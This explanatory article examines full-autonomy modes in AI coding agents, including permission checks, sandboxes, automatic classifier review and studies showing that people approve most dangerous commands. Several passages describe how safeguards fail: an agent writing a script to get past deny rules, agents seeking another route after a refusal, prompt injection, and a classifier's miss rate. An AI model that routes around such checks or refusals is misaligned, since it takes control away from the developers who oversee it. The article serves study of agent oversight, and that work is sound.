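# Full-autonomy modes in AI coding agents: why developers enable them and the case for earning trust first

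## What does a full-autonomy mode switch off?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by editing files, running commands and calling other tools in a loop. In the guide *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) defines an agent more loosely as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Well-known coding agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI, the code editor Cursor and Amazon's Kiro (a CLI, or command-line interface, is a program that runs in a terminal window). Agents often work on the developer's own computer, where, according to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, a shell command can do anything the user's account can do, including installing packages, deleting files and publishing code.

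For this reason, coding agents were usually built to show the user an approval prompt before any action that could change something, and to wait for an answer. All six products also have a setting that turns this prompt off, which developers call YOLO mode (from "you only live once") or bypass mode. The neutral term is full-autonomy mode, meaning a setting in which actions run with no approval prompt and no reviewer in the user's place.

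Approval prompts are meant to catch the model's bad decisions and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads steer it away from the user's task. But prompts take attention, and someone who answers dozens an hour may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Earned autonomy is a middle ground between constant prompts and none. An agent gets wider permissions only after a record of reliable work, and can lose them again.

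### One turn of the loop

A language model produces text and cannot act on a computer by itself. Some of that text proposes an action, which is a single tool call such as a shell command, a file edit or a network request. A surrounding program checks whether the action is allowed and, if so, runs it and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. In manual mode, the setting in which most actions that change something wait for the user's approval, the work goes roughly like this:

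1. The model proposes to read the test and the source file. The program lets this through, because reading inside the project folder needs no approval.
2. The model proposes to run the test suite. The program stops and asks.
3. The model sees the error message and proposes an edit to the source file. The program stops and asks.
4. The model proposes to run the tests again. The program stops and asks.

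Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, give the same example with the same three stops. They write that each prompt made sense on its own, but the interruptions added up on longer tasks, and many users responded by turning approvals off altogether.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks a proposed action in six steps, in a fixed order, before executing it. The first step is hooks, which are scripts that the user or the company has installed to inspect actions. The second is deny rules, and the third is ask rules, which name actions that always need a person's confirmation. The fourth is the permission mode, and the fifth is allow rules, which are stored rules that let a named kind of action run without a prompt. Claude Code asks the user only in the sixth step.

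Full autonomy takes effect at the fourth of Claude Code's permission checks. Claude Code approves nearly every action that reaches this check, without consulting the allow rules or asking the user. Hooks, deny rules and ask rules are checked earlier, so they still apply.

The program, not the model, enforces all of these checks. A developer can write "never push to the main branch" in the instructions, and this will influence what the model tries, but Anthropic says it does not change what Claude Code allows.

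### From manual mode to full autonomy

Most products offer several settings between the two extremes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code. Several of them look alike when the failing-test task goes smoothly, but they differ when the agent does something unexpected. Suppose the first fix makes things worse, and the model proposes `git reset --hard`, a command that discards every change the developer has not yet committed to the project's history, which may include a morning's work.

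In manual mode the developer sees a fourth prompt and can refuse. The next setting up accepts edits automatically, which removes the prompt at step 3, but the developer must still approve the two test runs and the reset. This setting covers slightly more than its name suggests, because it also accepts common filesystem commands inside the project folder. Anthropic includes `rm`, which deletes files, among them.

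An allow-rule for the test command would remove the other two stops. With both settings, the routine task runs without prompts, but the agent still has to ask the developer before the reset. This gives the agent a good deal of autonomy at little risk, but it depends on the developer knowing in advance which commands are routine. It also raises the question of trust persistence, which is how far a permission granted once carries over to later actions, sessions, projects and model versions.

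Automatic review requires no such foresight, because a second model, instead of the user, allows or blocks each action that the rules leave open. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and its reviewing model, the classifier, blocks `git reset --hard` by default. In Kiro's version, the program asks the user when the reviewing model cannot decide. For any reviewer, human or machine, the miss rate is the share of actions it should stop that it allows, the false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions it blocks, and the catch rate is the share of harmful actions it stops.

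In full autonomy the reset simply runs. The developer finds out afterwards.

An agent that never prompts can still lack full autonomy. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, meant for automated scripts, never prompts because it refuses almost everything the user has not approved beforehand. In Copilot CLI, autopilot mode lets the agent continue from step to step without new instructions, while the `--allow-all` option lets it act without asking permission. A developer can enable either without the other. According to GitHub, the program denies any action that would have needed approval if only autopilot is on.

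### Approval and sandboxing

Approval settings determine when the agent must ask for permission, but they don't limit which files, networks and credentials a command can reach once it runs. A sandbox sets that limit by enforcing a technical boundary around the agent's actions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* treats the two as separate layers with separate settings, and Codex CLI is the clearest example of how they combine.

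By default, in a project under version control, Codex runs commands and edits files inside the project folder without asking, and the operating system stops those commands from writing elsewhere or using the network. Fixing the failing test would produce no prompts, as long as the tests don't need the network or write outside the folder. `git reset --hard` could not go through unnoticed, because it has to write to the project's `.git` folder, which the sandbox keeps read-only, but an edit that ruins a source file could still go through unnoticed.

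From this starting point, a developer can remove one or both layers. `--ask-for-approval never` turns off the prompts but keeps the sandbox, so the agent can do only what the sandbox allows. `--yolo` removes both. Both options give the agent full autonomy in the sense that nobody reviews its actions, but what it could damage is very different in each case.

The risk also depends on the machine. A container is an isolated environment with its own file system. If an agent runs in full-autonomy mode inside one that has a copy of the project but no passwords or network connection, a bad command can destroy only the copy. On a laptop that stores the keys to a company's production systems, the same mode lets the agent delete a live database. Willison prefers to use "someone else's computer", such as a rented cloud environment, because that limits the damage.

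But a container protects only what is outside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's login credentials. Automatic review does not fill this gap. Giri and Raina note that their reviewer determines which actions need approval but does not limit what a shell command can access. LangChain's *Approval modes*, which documents similar settings for another coding agent, makes the same point about that agent's automatic mode.

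### The switch in six products

The names of the switches are poor guides to what they do. `--yolo` removes the sandbox in Codex, but in Gemini CLI, where the sandbox is normally off, the same flag turns it on by default, according to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*. Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026), a post by a company that sells sandboxes for agents, counts Codex's `--full-auto` among the YOLO switches, but OpenAI documents it as an outdated option and directs users to a sandboxed command instead. Cursor's *Run modes* shows neither a sandbox nor a classifier in the most permissive setting.

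| Product | Switch | Sandbox while it is on | What can still stop an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | Separate setting | Hooks, deny rules, ask rules, a prompt before some drastic deletions |
| OpenAI's Codex CLI | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` | Removed | No approval prompts and no sandbox |
| Google's Gemini CLI | `--yolo` | On by default | The sandbox boundary |
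| GitHub's Copilot CLI | `--allow-all`, or `--yolo` | Separate setting | Deny rules |
| Cursor | "Run Everything" | None | Every tool call runs automatically |
| Kiro | `--trust-all-tools` | Separate setting | Deny rules |

Claude Code keeps the longest list of protections. Even in bypass mode, it prompts the user before running an `rm` command that would delete the home directory or the root of the file system. But users can turn this prompt off, and Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss some commands. Deny rules have a similar weakness. A rule against writing to a folder named `secrets` blocks the agent's editing tools and any shell commands that the program recognises as writing there, but the agent can still write and run a script that opens the folder. Anthropic points users who want a firm barrier to the sandbox, which the operating system enforces.

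Bypass mode removes other protections entirely. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before changing protected files, including the scripts that run whenever a terminal opens and most of its own configuration folder. In bypass mode, it changes them without asking. Any subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task, inherit the same permissions.

The companies put some limits on turning the mode on. Claude Code requires the user to accept a warning the first time, and it will not start in bypass mode with administrator rights outside a recognised sandbox. According to the September 2026 text of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it also ignores a project's own settings file if that file would turn the mode on. Otherwise, a downloaded project could give full autonomy to the agent that opens it. In Kiro, the mode lasts for one session. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox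 Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a central file that lets a company forbid its developers to turn off either Codex's approvals or its sandbox.

The companies mostly advise users to limit or avoid these modes. Anthropic reserves bypass mode for isolated environments, GitHub strongly recommends the same for `--allow-all`, and in May 2026 Cursor told users never to use "Run Everything". Yet the products do not always match the advice. When a Copilot CLI user enters autopilot mode without having granted every permission, the program offers three options, the first of which is "Enable all permissions (recommended)".

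### From YOLO mode to automatic review

According to Docker, YOLO mode appeared first in Cursor and next in Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In September of that year, Willison wrote that each coding agent had its own version. For a while, developers could in practice either answer frequent prompts, write rules by hand, or use neither.

Several coding agents gained automatic review in 2026. OpenAI added it to Codex in March as an experimental option, according to Vaughan. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents the mode as a middle path for developers who would otherwise skip permissions. Cursor followed on 29 May, vibecodehq reported, and by 23 June its documentation listed automatic review as the default, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). Kiro added its version on 10 November, off by default.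 Google, meanwhile, began moving users from Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI. Under the plan in Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026), Gemini CLI stopped serving free users and individual subscribers on 18 June but remains available to companies and through paid API keys.

In August 2026, auto mode became Claude Code's default mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Later versions extended it to all interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, with exceptions for users and companies that choose another setting. This changes what a full-autonomy mode removes. A Codex or Copilot CLI user who switches from the defaults to `--yolo` gives up their own chance to refuse an action. For a Claude Code user on the current default, turning on full autonomy mainly removes a second model that was already approving or refusing actions for them.

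## Who turns approval off, and why?

Many developers turn approval off, and experienced ones do so more often. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. People who had run fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, meaning they approved no actions manually, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%.

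Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, though it adds that some users may simply have been changing the default to suit their preferences. The rise may also partly reflect self-selection. The analysis includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out on 18 February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to turn off approval prompts from the start.

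Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

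That is plausible, but these two separate averages don't show that the people who turned approval off were the ones interrupting. Most interruptions also seem to have had little to do with danger. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Stopping a harmful action was not among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

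### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes from the study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that people were giving existing models more autonomy. The rest of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

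Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic warns that the five-hour figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs. A 50% success rate is also a weak reason to leave an agent unsupervised.

The larger problem is that all of this evidence concerns ability. An agent can complete a task and still delete something valuable along the way, which a measure of task success might miss. For the staff figures, Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded. The study makes a reasonable case that many people could give agents longer tasks, but it does not show that they could safely stop checking what the agents do.

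### Counting sessions and counting people

Four later figures describe how common full autonomy is. Three come from usage data, two in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and one in Giri and Raina's post on Kiro. The fourth comes from Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. The four figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend or a ranking.

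| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 20%, rising to over 40% | Claude Code sessions with no manual approval, by the user's experience | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| 25% | Interactive Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| 62% | Claude Code users who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Anthropic, August 2026 |
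| 13.4% | Interactive Kiro CLI sessions that started with `trust-all-tools` on, in one sample week | Giri and Raina, November 2026 |
| 63% | Survey respondents who rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot | Stack Overflow, April 2026 |

The 62% figure is the broadest because it counts both users who once clicked "don't ask again" for a command that lists files and users who never work with approval on. The 25% and 13.4% figures measure more similar behavior, but the products differ in how often they ask for approval. Kiro requested permission before only 15.8% of tool calls in the sample week, so its users may have had less reason to turn the prompts off. Both figures exclude automated runs, where nobody is there to answer a prompt.

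The survey and the usage data may be consistent. Suppose one developer in ten runs ten sessions a day in bypass mode, and the other nine run three each with approval on. Then 27% of sessions start in bypass mode, although 90% of developers never use it. Heavy users account for a disproportionate share of sessions, and Anthropic's February study suggests that they are also the most likely to turn approval off.

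Both companies published their figures in posts promoting automatic review, which gives them an interest in showing that many people skip approval. Stack Overflow's respondents described their own habits and may overstate how closely they supervise. In the same survey, 60% said they block agents from making unapproved system changes.

### The reasons developers give

Most of the reasons concern attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. One interviewee, who sometimes bypasses permissions from the start, said prompts defeat the purpose of working faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A Kiro user quoted by Giri and Raina wrote that constant approval "kills momentum" on longer tasks. An Amazon employee counted 15 approval requests for basic commands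 while an agent set up one workspace.

Deadlines make this worse. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they decided not to read anything the agent produced, only to test it and ship it. Others had got used to the permission prompts. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues warn against taking repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

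Some developers are less vigilant because they rely on a controlled environment for protection. Three interviewees said they pay less attention to prompts when the agent works in one, and 82.2% of the survey respondents were more willing to grant permission there. This is a sounder reason than fatigue, as long as the environment actually keeps the agent away from anything valuable.

Approval prompts are also a problem for long tasks, because somebody has to be there to answer them. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three finished proposals for code changes in the morning. The agent had worked until 5 a.m. If it had asked for approval at 10:05, it would have waited all night. Zhou also runs three or four sessions at once during the day, and with prompts on, any of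 them could stop while he was busy with another.

Anthropic published Vorwerck's article and chose the customers in it. They all use auto mode, so a classifier still checks their agents' actions. But the same practical problem appears in Anthropic's data on customers who build their own agents on its models. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic's first explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude estimated both percentages, and it tended to overestimate how often a person was involved.

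Willison (2025) makes the most enthusiastic case for full autonomy in *Living dangerously with Claude*, a talk to Claude Code users in San Francisco. He said that Claude Code feels like "a completely different product" in YOLO mode, which turns approval off, because the user can hand over a problem and do something else instead of following everything the agent does. He had completed three projects this way in 48 hours, all things he was curious about but would not have made time for. In one, the agent spent 40 minutes getting a text-recognition model to run on unfamiliar hardware while he had breakfast, and needed only three further instructions.

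Willison argued in the same talk that nobody should use the mode, because of prompt injection, and resolved the contradiction by telling the audience to use it in a sandbox. His hardware experiment ran in a fresh container, and most of his code is public. His experience shows what an agent can do when it doesn't have to stop for approval, but it comes from work where a mistake or a leak would have done little harm.

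These reasons call for different remedies. Developers whose concentration keeps breaking need fewer prompts, and allow-rules for routine commands may be enough. Those who run agents overnight need the agent to continue, or move on to other work, without waiting for an answer. Neither group has to give the agent unlimited permissions, though in most products full autonomy has been the quickest way to get what they need.

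### Developers who keep approval on

Many developers restrict the same tools. In the interview study *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one engineer was alarmed to realise during a coding session that the agent could run scripts on his computer. Several others had limited their agents' permissions because they worried about unintended actions, and had worked out how to do so without guidance from their employers. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time, while 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring.

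The same developer may turn approval off for some tasks and keep it on for others. Zhou uses auto mode for all of his own coding, but when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he switches back and checks each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, turns auto mode off when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. In Vorwerck's account, all three keep approval for actions that would affect someone else or be hard to undo.

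### Does skipping prompts raise output?

Anthropic argues that fewer prompts also mean more work done. It reports that among adopters on its Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others to review and merge into a project). Anthropic does not describe the comparison group or the period, or say whether it counted all pull requests opened or only those merged.

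The figure compares people who chose auto mode with people who did not, and the two groups probably differed beforehand. Harding (2026) shows how much this can matter in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, a study of 2,172 developer-weeks of work from late 2025. Harding runs GitClear, a company that sells code analytics. On a measure that combines the number of saved changes with an estimate of lasting code, regular users of AI tools produced 4.2 times as much as non-users, but only 25% more than they themselves had a year earlier. Harding says most of the gap between users and non-users arises because heavy users are more often senior engineers or work at fast-moving startups, and because developers use AI more in their busiest weeks.

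There is similar evidence of self-selection at Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none, and were also more likely to keep using it. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have overstated the tool's effect, because users tended to be more productive already.

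Murphy-Hill and colleagues instead compared adopters' output with an estimate of what it would have been without the tools, and found that they merged about 24% more pull requests. This figure is similar to Anthropic's but doesn't support it, because it measures the effect of starting to use Claude Code or Copilot CLI at all, whatever the approval setting. The researchers, whose employer owns GitHub and sells Copilot CLI, also caution that the number of merged pull requests is not a measure of the value they deliver.

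Approval prompts take time, so auto mode could well affect output, but the size of the effect is unknown. A fair test would randomly assign developers to approval modes and track how much review and repair the extra pull requests caused. Even a good result for auto mode would not show how much more output, if any, developers gain by also removing the classifier, as full autonomy does.

### A survey of 203 developers

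Usage data show which setting people chose, but not how carefully they check what is still left for them to review. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) at North Carolina State University and the University of Oklahoma surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about both. They recruited participants in August and September 2026, first through referrals and social media, mainly LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, to reach developers outside North America. Participants could receive six dollars.

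The researchers received 583 submissions and discarded almost two-thirds. The first checks removed 122, including duplicates, failed attention checks and five respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. They then noticed that completion times among the LinkedIn and referral responses fell into two groups, divided at about 13 minutes, and removed 251 faster responses. A manual review excluded seven more. That left 124 people from LinkedIn and referrals and 79 from Prolific.

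The time limit removed about two-thirds of the LinkedIn and referral responses that had passed the first checks, so the sample depends a good deal on where the researchers set that limit. But it removed nobody from Prolific, and the main results were in the same direction in both groups. Half of the final respondents used agents daily, 79% used Claude Code and 64% lived in the United States. Wu and colleagues do not present them as representative of all developers. The answers are self-reports about the past month, and nobody checked them against logs.

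#### Autonomy by developer and by activity

Respondents rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Testing received a 4 or 5 from 53% of them and documentation from 51%, against 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. To compare these differences with those between people, the researchers treated each rating as a sum:

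rating = overall average + developer effect + activity effect + remainder

Differences between developers accounted for an estimated 27.6% of the total variation in ratings (95% confidence interval 22.7–32.7%), while differences between activities accounted for 2.1% (0.4–4.8%). Knowing who the developer is therefore helps far more in predicting the rating than knowing what kind of work the agent is doing.

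It leaves the remaining 70.3% unexplained, which includes measurement error but also cases where one developer trusts an agent with testing and not planning while another does the reverse. Some of the difference between developers may come from how they read the scale. Risk also varies within an activity, since "testing" can mean running a small script on a laptop or trying something on a live system. Kunsman's habit of returning to manual checks for production work would hardly show up in such ratings.

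Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more than the stakes of each task, and that many tools may encourage this by setting permissions for a whole session or project. In 48 of 77 combinations of activity and action type, developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. Higher autonomy was not associated with greater use of any safeguard.

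#### Checking code and checking actions

The survey's main finding is that developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. About half of the respondents (105 people) said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, but 61% of them often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other respondents was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

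Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action and counted any respondent who was lax about at least one. Internet access, external services and connected tools got the least scrutiny, with 36% often approving them without close review. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, the figure was 21%. The researchers acknowledge that quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar and harmless, and they did not ask about allow-rules. The 21% figure is therefore more worrying, because few requests to read secrets are routine.

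Developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, were less likely to let four of the more dangerous action types through unchecked, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The researchers think a diff may help because it gives people something concrete to check. A shell command has no such preview, and its effects may never appear in the code. Only 20% of respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents had done.

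Developers who knew about the dangers were, if anything, less careful. Of the 147 who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported none. After the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, the odds were still about 2.8 times as high for those who knew of an incident. This adjustment matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents and also face more prompts.

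This finding counts against the hope that warnings alone will make developers read prompts. So does the result for the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, who reported less careful approval than the others for six of the seven action types. The finding about incidents doesn't show that hearing about one makes developers careless, though, because its comparison group was small, the survey did not measure how many prompts each person faced, and people who tick many boxes would tend to report both more incidents and more lapses.

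Some of these developers may have switched from approving each action to watching the agent work, as Anthropic suggests its experienced users do. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching may be a good way to keep an agent on task, but these answers are little evidence that it replaces a check on dangerous actions.

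Respondents also found supervision tiring. Agents had reduced the workload of 83% of them, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Those who found monitoring or approval requests more demanding were somewhat more likely to accept code they did not fully understand. They also tended to report less satisfaction and more self-doubt.

#### What would make developers grant more autonomy

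Wu and colleagues asked respondents an open question about what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. They sorted the 175 usable answers into four categories, and an answer could fall into more than one. They also asked respondents what one thing they would fix or add, and got 97 usable answers.

| What developers want | Meaning | To grant more autonomy | As the one improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
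| Reliable | Gets the work right, checks it and fits it to the project | 66% | 60% |
| Observable | Shows what it does and why, and asks instead of guessing | 35% | 13% |
| Bounded | Works within permissions and security limits that the developer can adjust | 34% | 11% |
| Reversible | Limits the damage of mistakes or lets the developer undo them | 19% | 8% |

Reliability ranked first on both questions, which fits the idea that an agent should earn its autonomy. Developers already act on this idea to some extent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably several times.

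But 59% of the answers about autonomy asked for at least one of the other three qualities, which a good record cannot supply because they depend on how the product works and where the agent runs. Among the 90 people who answered both questions, 28% asked for observability when asked about autonomy, compared with 14% when asked about the one improvement. For limits on the agent, the shares were 32% and 12%. One respondent would give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily cause "a large, silent failure".

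## Does approving each action protect anyone?

An approval prompt protects the user only if they recognise a dangerous request and refuse it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, only about one person in seven did so. The experiment has real weaknesses, and Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer that did better than the participants. But older research on warnings also gives good reason to expect people to miss many dangerous requests.

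### Why people stop reading prompts

Even careful users can develop approval fatigue. Most requests are harmless, so reading one closely usually tells them nothing useful, while clicking "yes" lets them get on with their work. Suppose one request in 5,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly. A developer would then spend almost 14 hours reading for each chance to stop a dangerous one. Few people would keep that up, especially as each harmless request they approve leads them to expect that the next will probably be fine too.

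In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on people who supervise automated industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge added that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log is a classic way to force them to pay attention, but they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Developers can likewise click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

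Still, people don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Firefox users continued past only 7.2% of malware warnings, but Chrome users continued past 70.2% of warnings that the browser could not verify a website's identity.

One likely reason is that the malware warnings were almost always right, whereas many identity warnings were probably about harmless sites with faulty settings. Repetition may also matter. Chrome showed the identity warning on every visit, while Firefox, whose users continued past 33% of these warnings, remembered by default which sites they had accepted. Akhawe and Felt thought Chrome users might pay less attention because they saw more warnings, but could not separate this from the effect of counting repeat visits, since someone who accepts one site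 and visits it nine times adds nine click-throughs in Chrome and only one in Firefox.

Like the identity warnings, an agent's approval prompts come often and usually concern something harmless. Even users who pay attention to a prompt may not understand it. Phone apps have long asked for permissions too, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on permission prompts which found that showing people a request does not ensure they understand it.

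Habituation may already be affecting how people review agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on public GitHub projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

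Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits these results best. But they did not measure code quality, so they cannot rule out that the agents improved. The drop in comments could have either cause, since better code would also need fewer comments.

### What approval rates show

Users approve nearly everything agents ask for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate in Claude Code at 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic reported 97% in August. Giri and Raina found a rate of 97.1% in a one-week sample from Kiro.

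Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate is weak evidence for it. Most requests are harmless, as Anthropic also says, so a careful user would approve most of them too. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *f* the share of harmless requests that users refuse, and *m* the share of harmful requests that they approve, then:

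approval rate = (1 − *h*) × (1 − *f*) + *h* × *m*

A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users are catching harmful requests. Suppose 0.5% of requests are harmful and users refuse 2.6% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they wanted something done differently. The approval rate would be 96.9% if users caught every harmful request and 97.4% if they missed them all, and both round to 97%. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have made fewer requests worth refusing.

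Users are much more critical of plans than of commands. Claude Code can propose a plan and ask for approval before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. Part of the gap would probably exist even if users read plans and commands with equal care. A plan contains more to disagree with, and a developer who hasn't spotted any danger can still reject one because they prefer another approach.

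### An experiment with 1,053 testers

A better test of approval is to show people a request that is certainly dangerous and count how many refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

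The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

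Auto mode and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently even harder for people to catch, so adding a human check may do little to make up for its mistakes.

The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but so might differences between testers. People who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and they probably miss more at any point. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command.

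Even testers who had answered few prompts rejected only 17% of dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. Some testers may already have been in the habit of approving prompts. Attention may also fade almost at once. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), a digital agency's blog post, cites a 2020 review of eye-tracking and brain-imaging studies that found attention starts to decline at two or three exposures. Other testers may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what it did.

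### How far the result applies to real work

The testers had little reason to care, because nothing of their own was at risk. Earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 experiment in which 53% of the 57 participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. In a later experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or were trying to complete the task.

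Developers working on their own projects would therefore probably catch more than 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Even if they caught three times as many, they would still miss most of them.

The experiment was also easier than real work because the command was clearly dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives a harder case. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. Developers run this command all the time, but what it deletes depends on the project's build instructions. It can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, although the prompt looks the same in both. The paper's tests pair each dangerous task with a safe one that has the same request and command. Such pairs would also test human reviewers more realistically.

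A prompt for `python3 setup.py` has the same weakness, since approving it allows whatever the script contains. Paying closer attention to such a prompt would not help much, because the developer would have to open the script to see what it does. The example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them.

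Refusing a command doesn't always prevent the harm either. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are built to look for another route after a refusal, so a developer who rejects one command may then face another with the same effect. Approval can also come too late. According to Digital Applied, Kiro's documentation in August 2026 called its supervised mode "a code review workflow, not a security control", and the agent wrote its changes to disk before the user reviewed them.

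Anthropic commissioned the experiment and used it to justify making auto mode the default. It published no figure for how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in the experiment. The omission matters because a reviewer who refused every command would catch every harmful one. It is also unclear how much programming the testers normally did. The article calls them professional testers, while the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces, calls them developers.

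For these reasons, the exact figure of 13.6% deserves little weight. The finding that people miss most dangerous commands is more credible, because the shortfall was so large and was present from early in the sessions. Willison, who was more doubtful about Anthropic's claims on prompt injection, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He also noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

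### Deferring without fatigue

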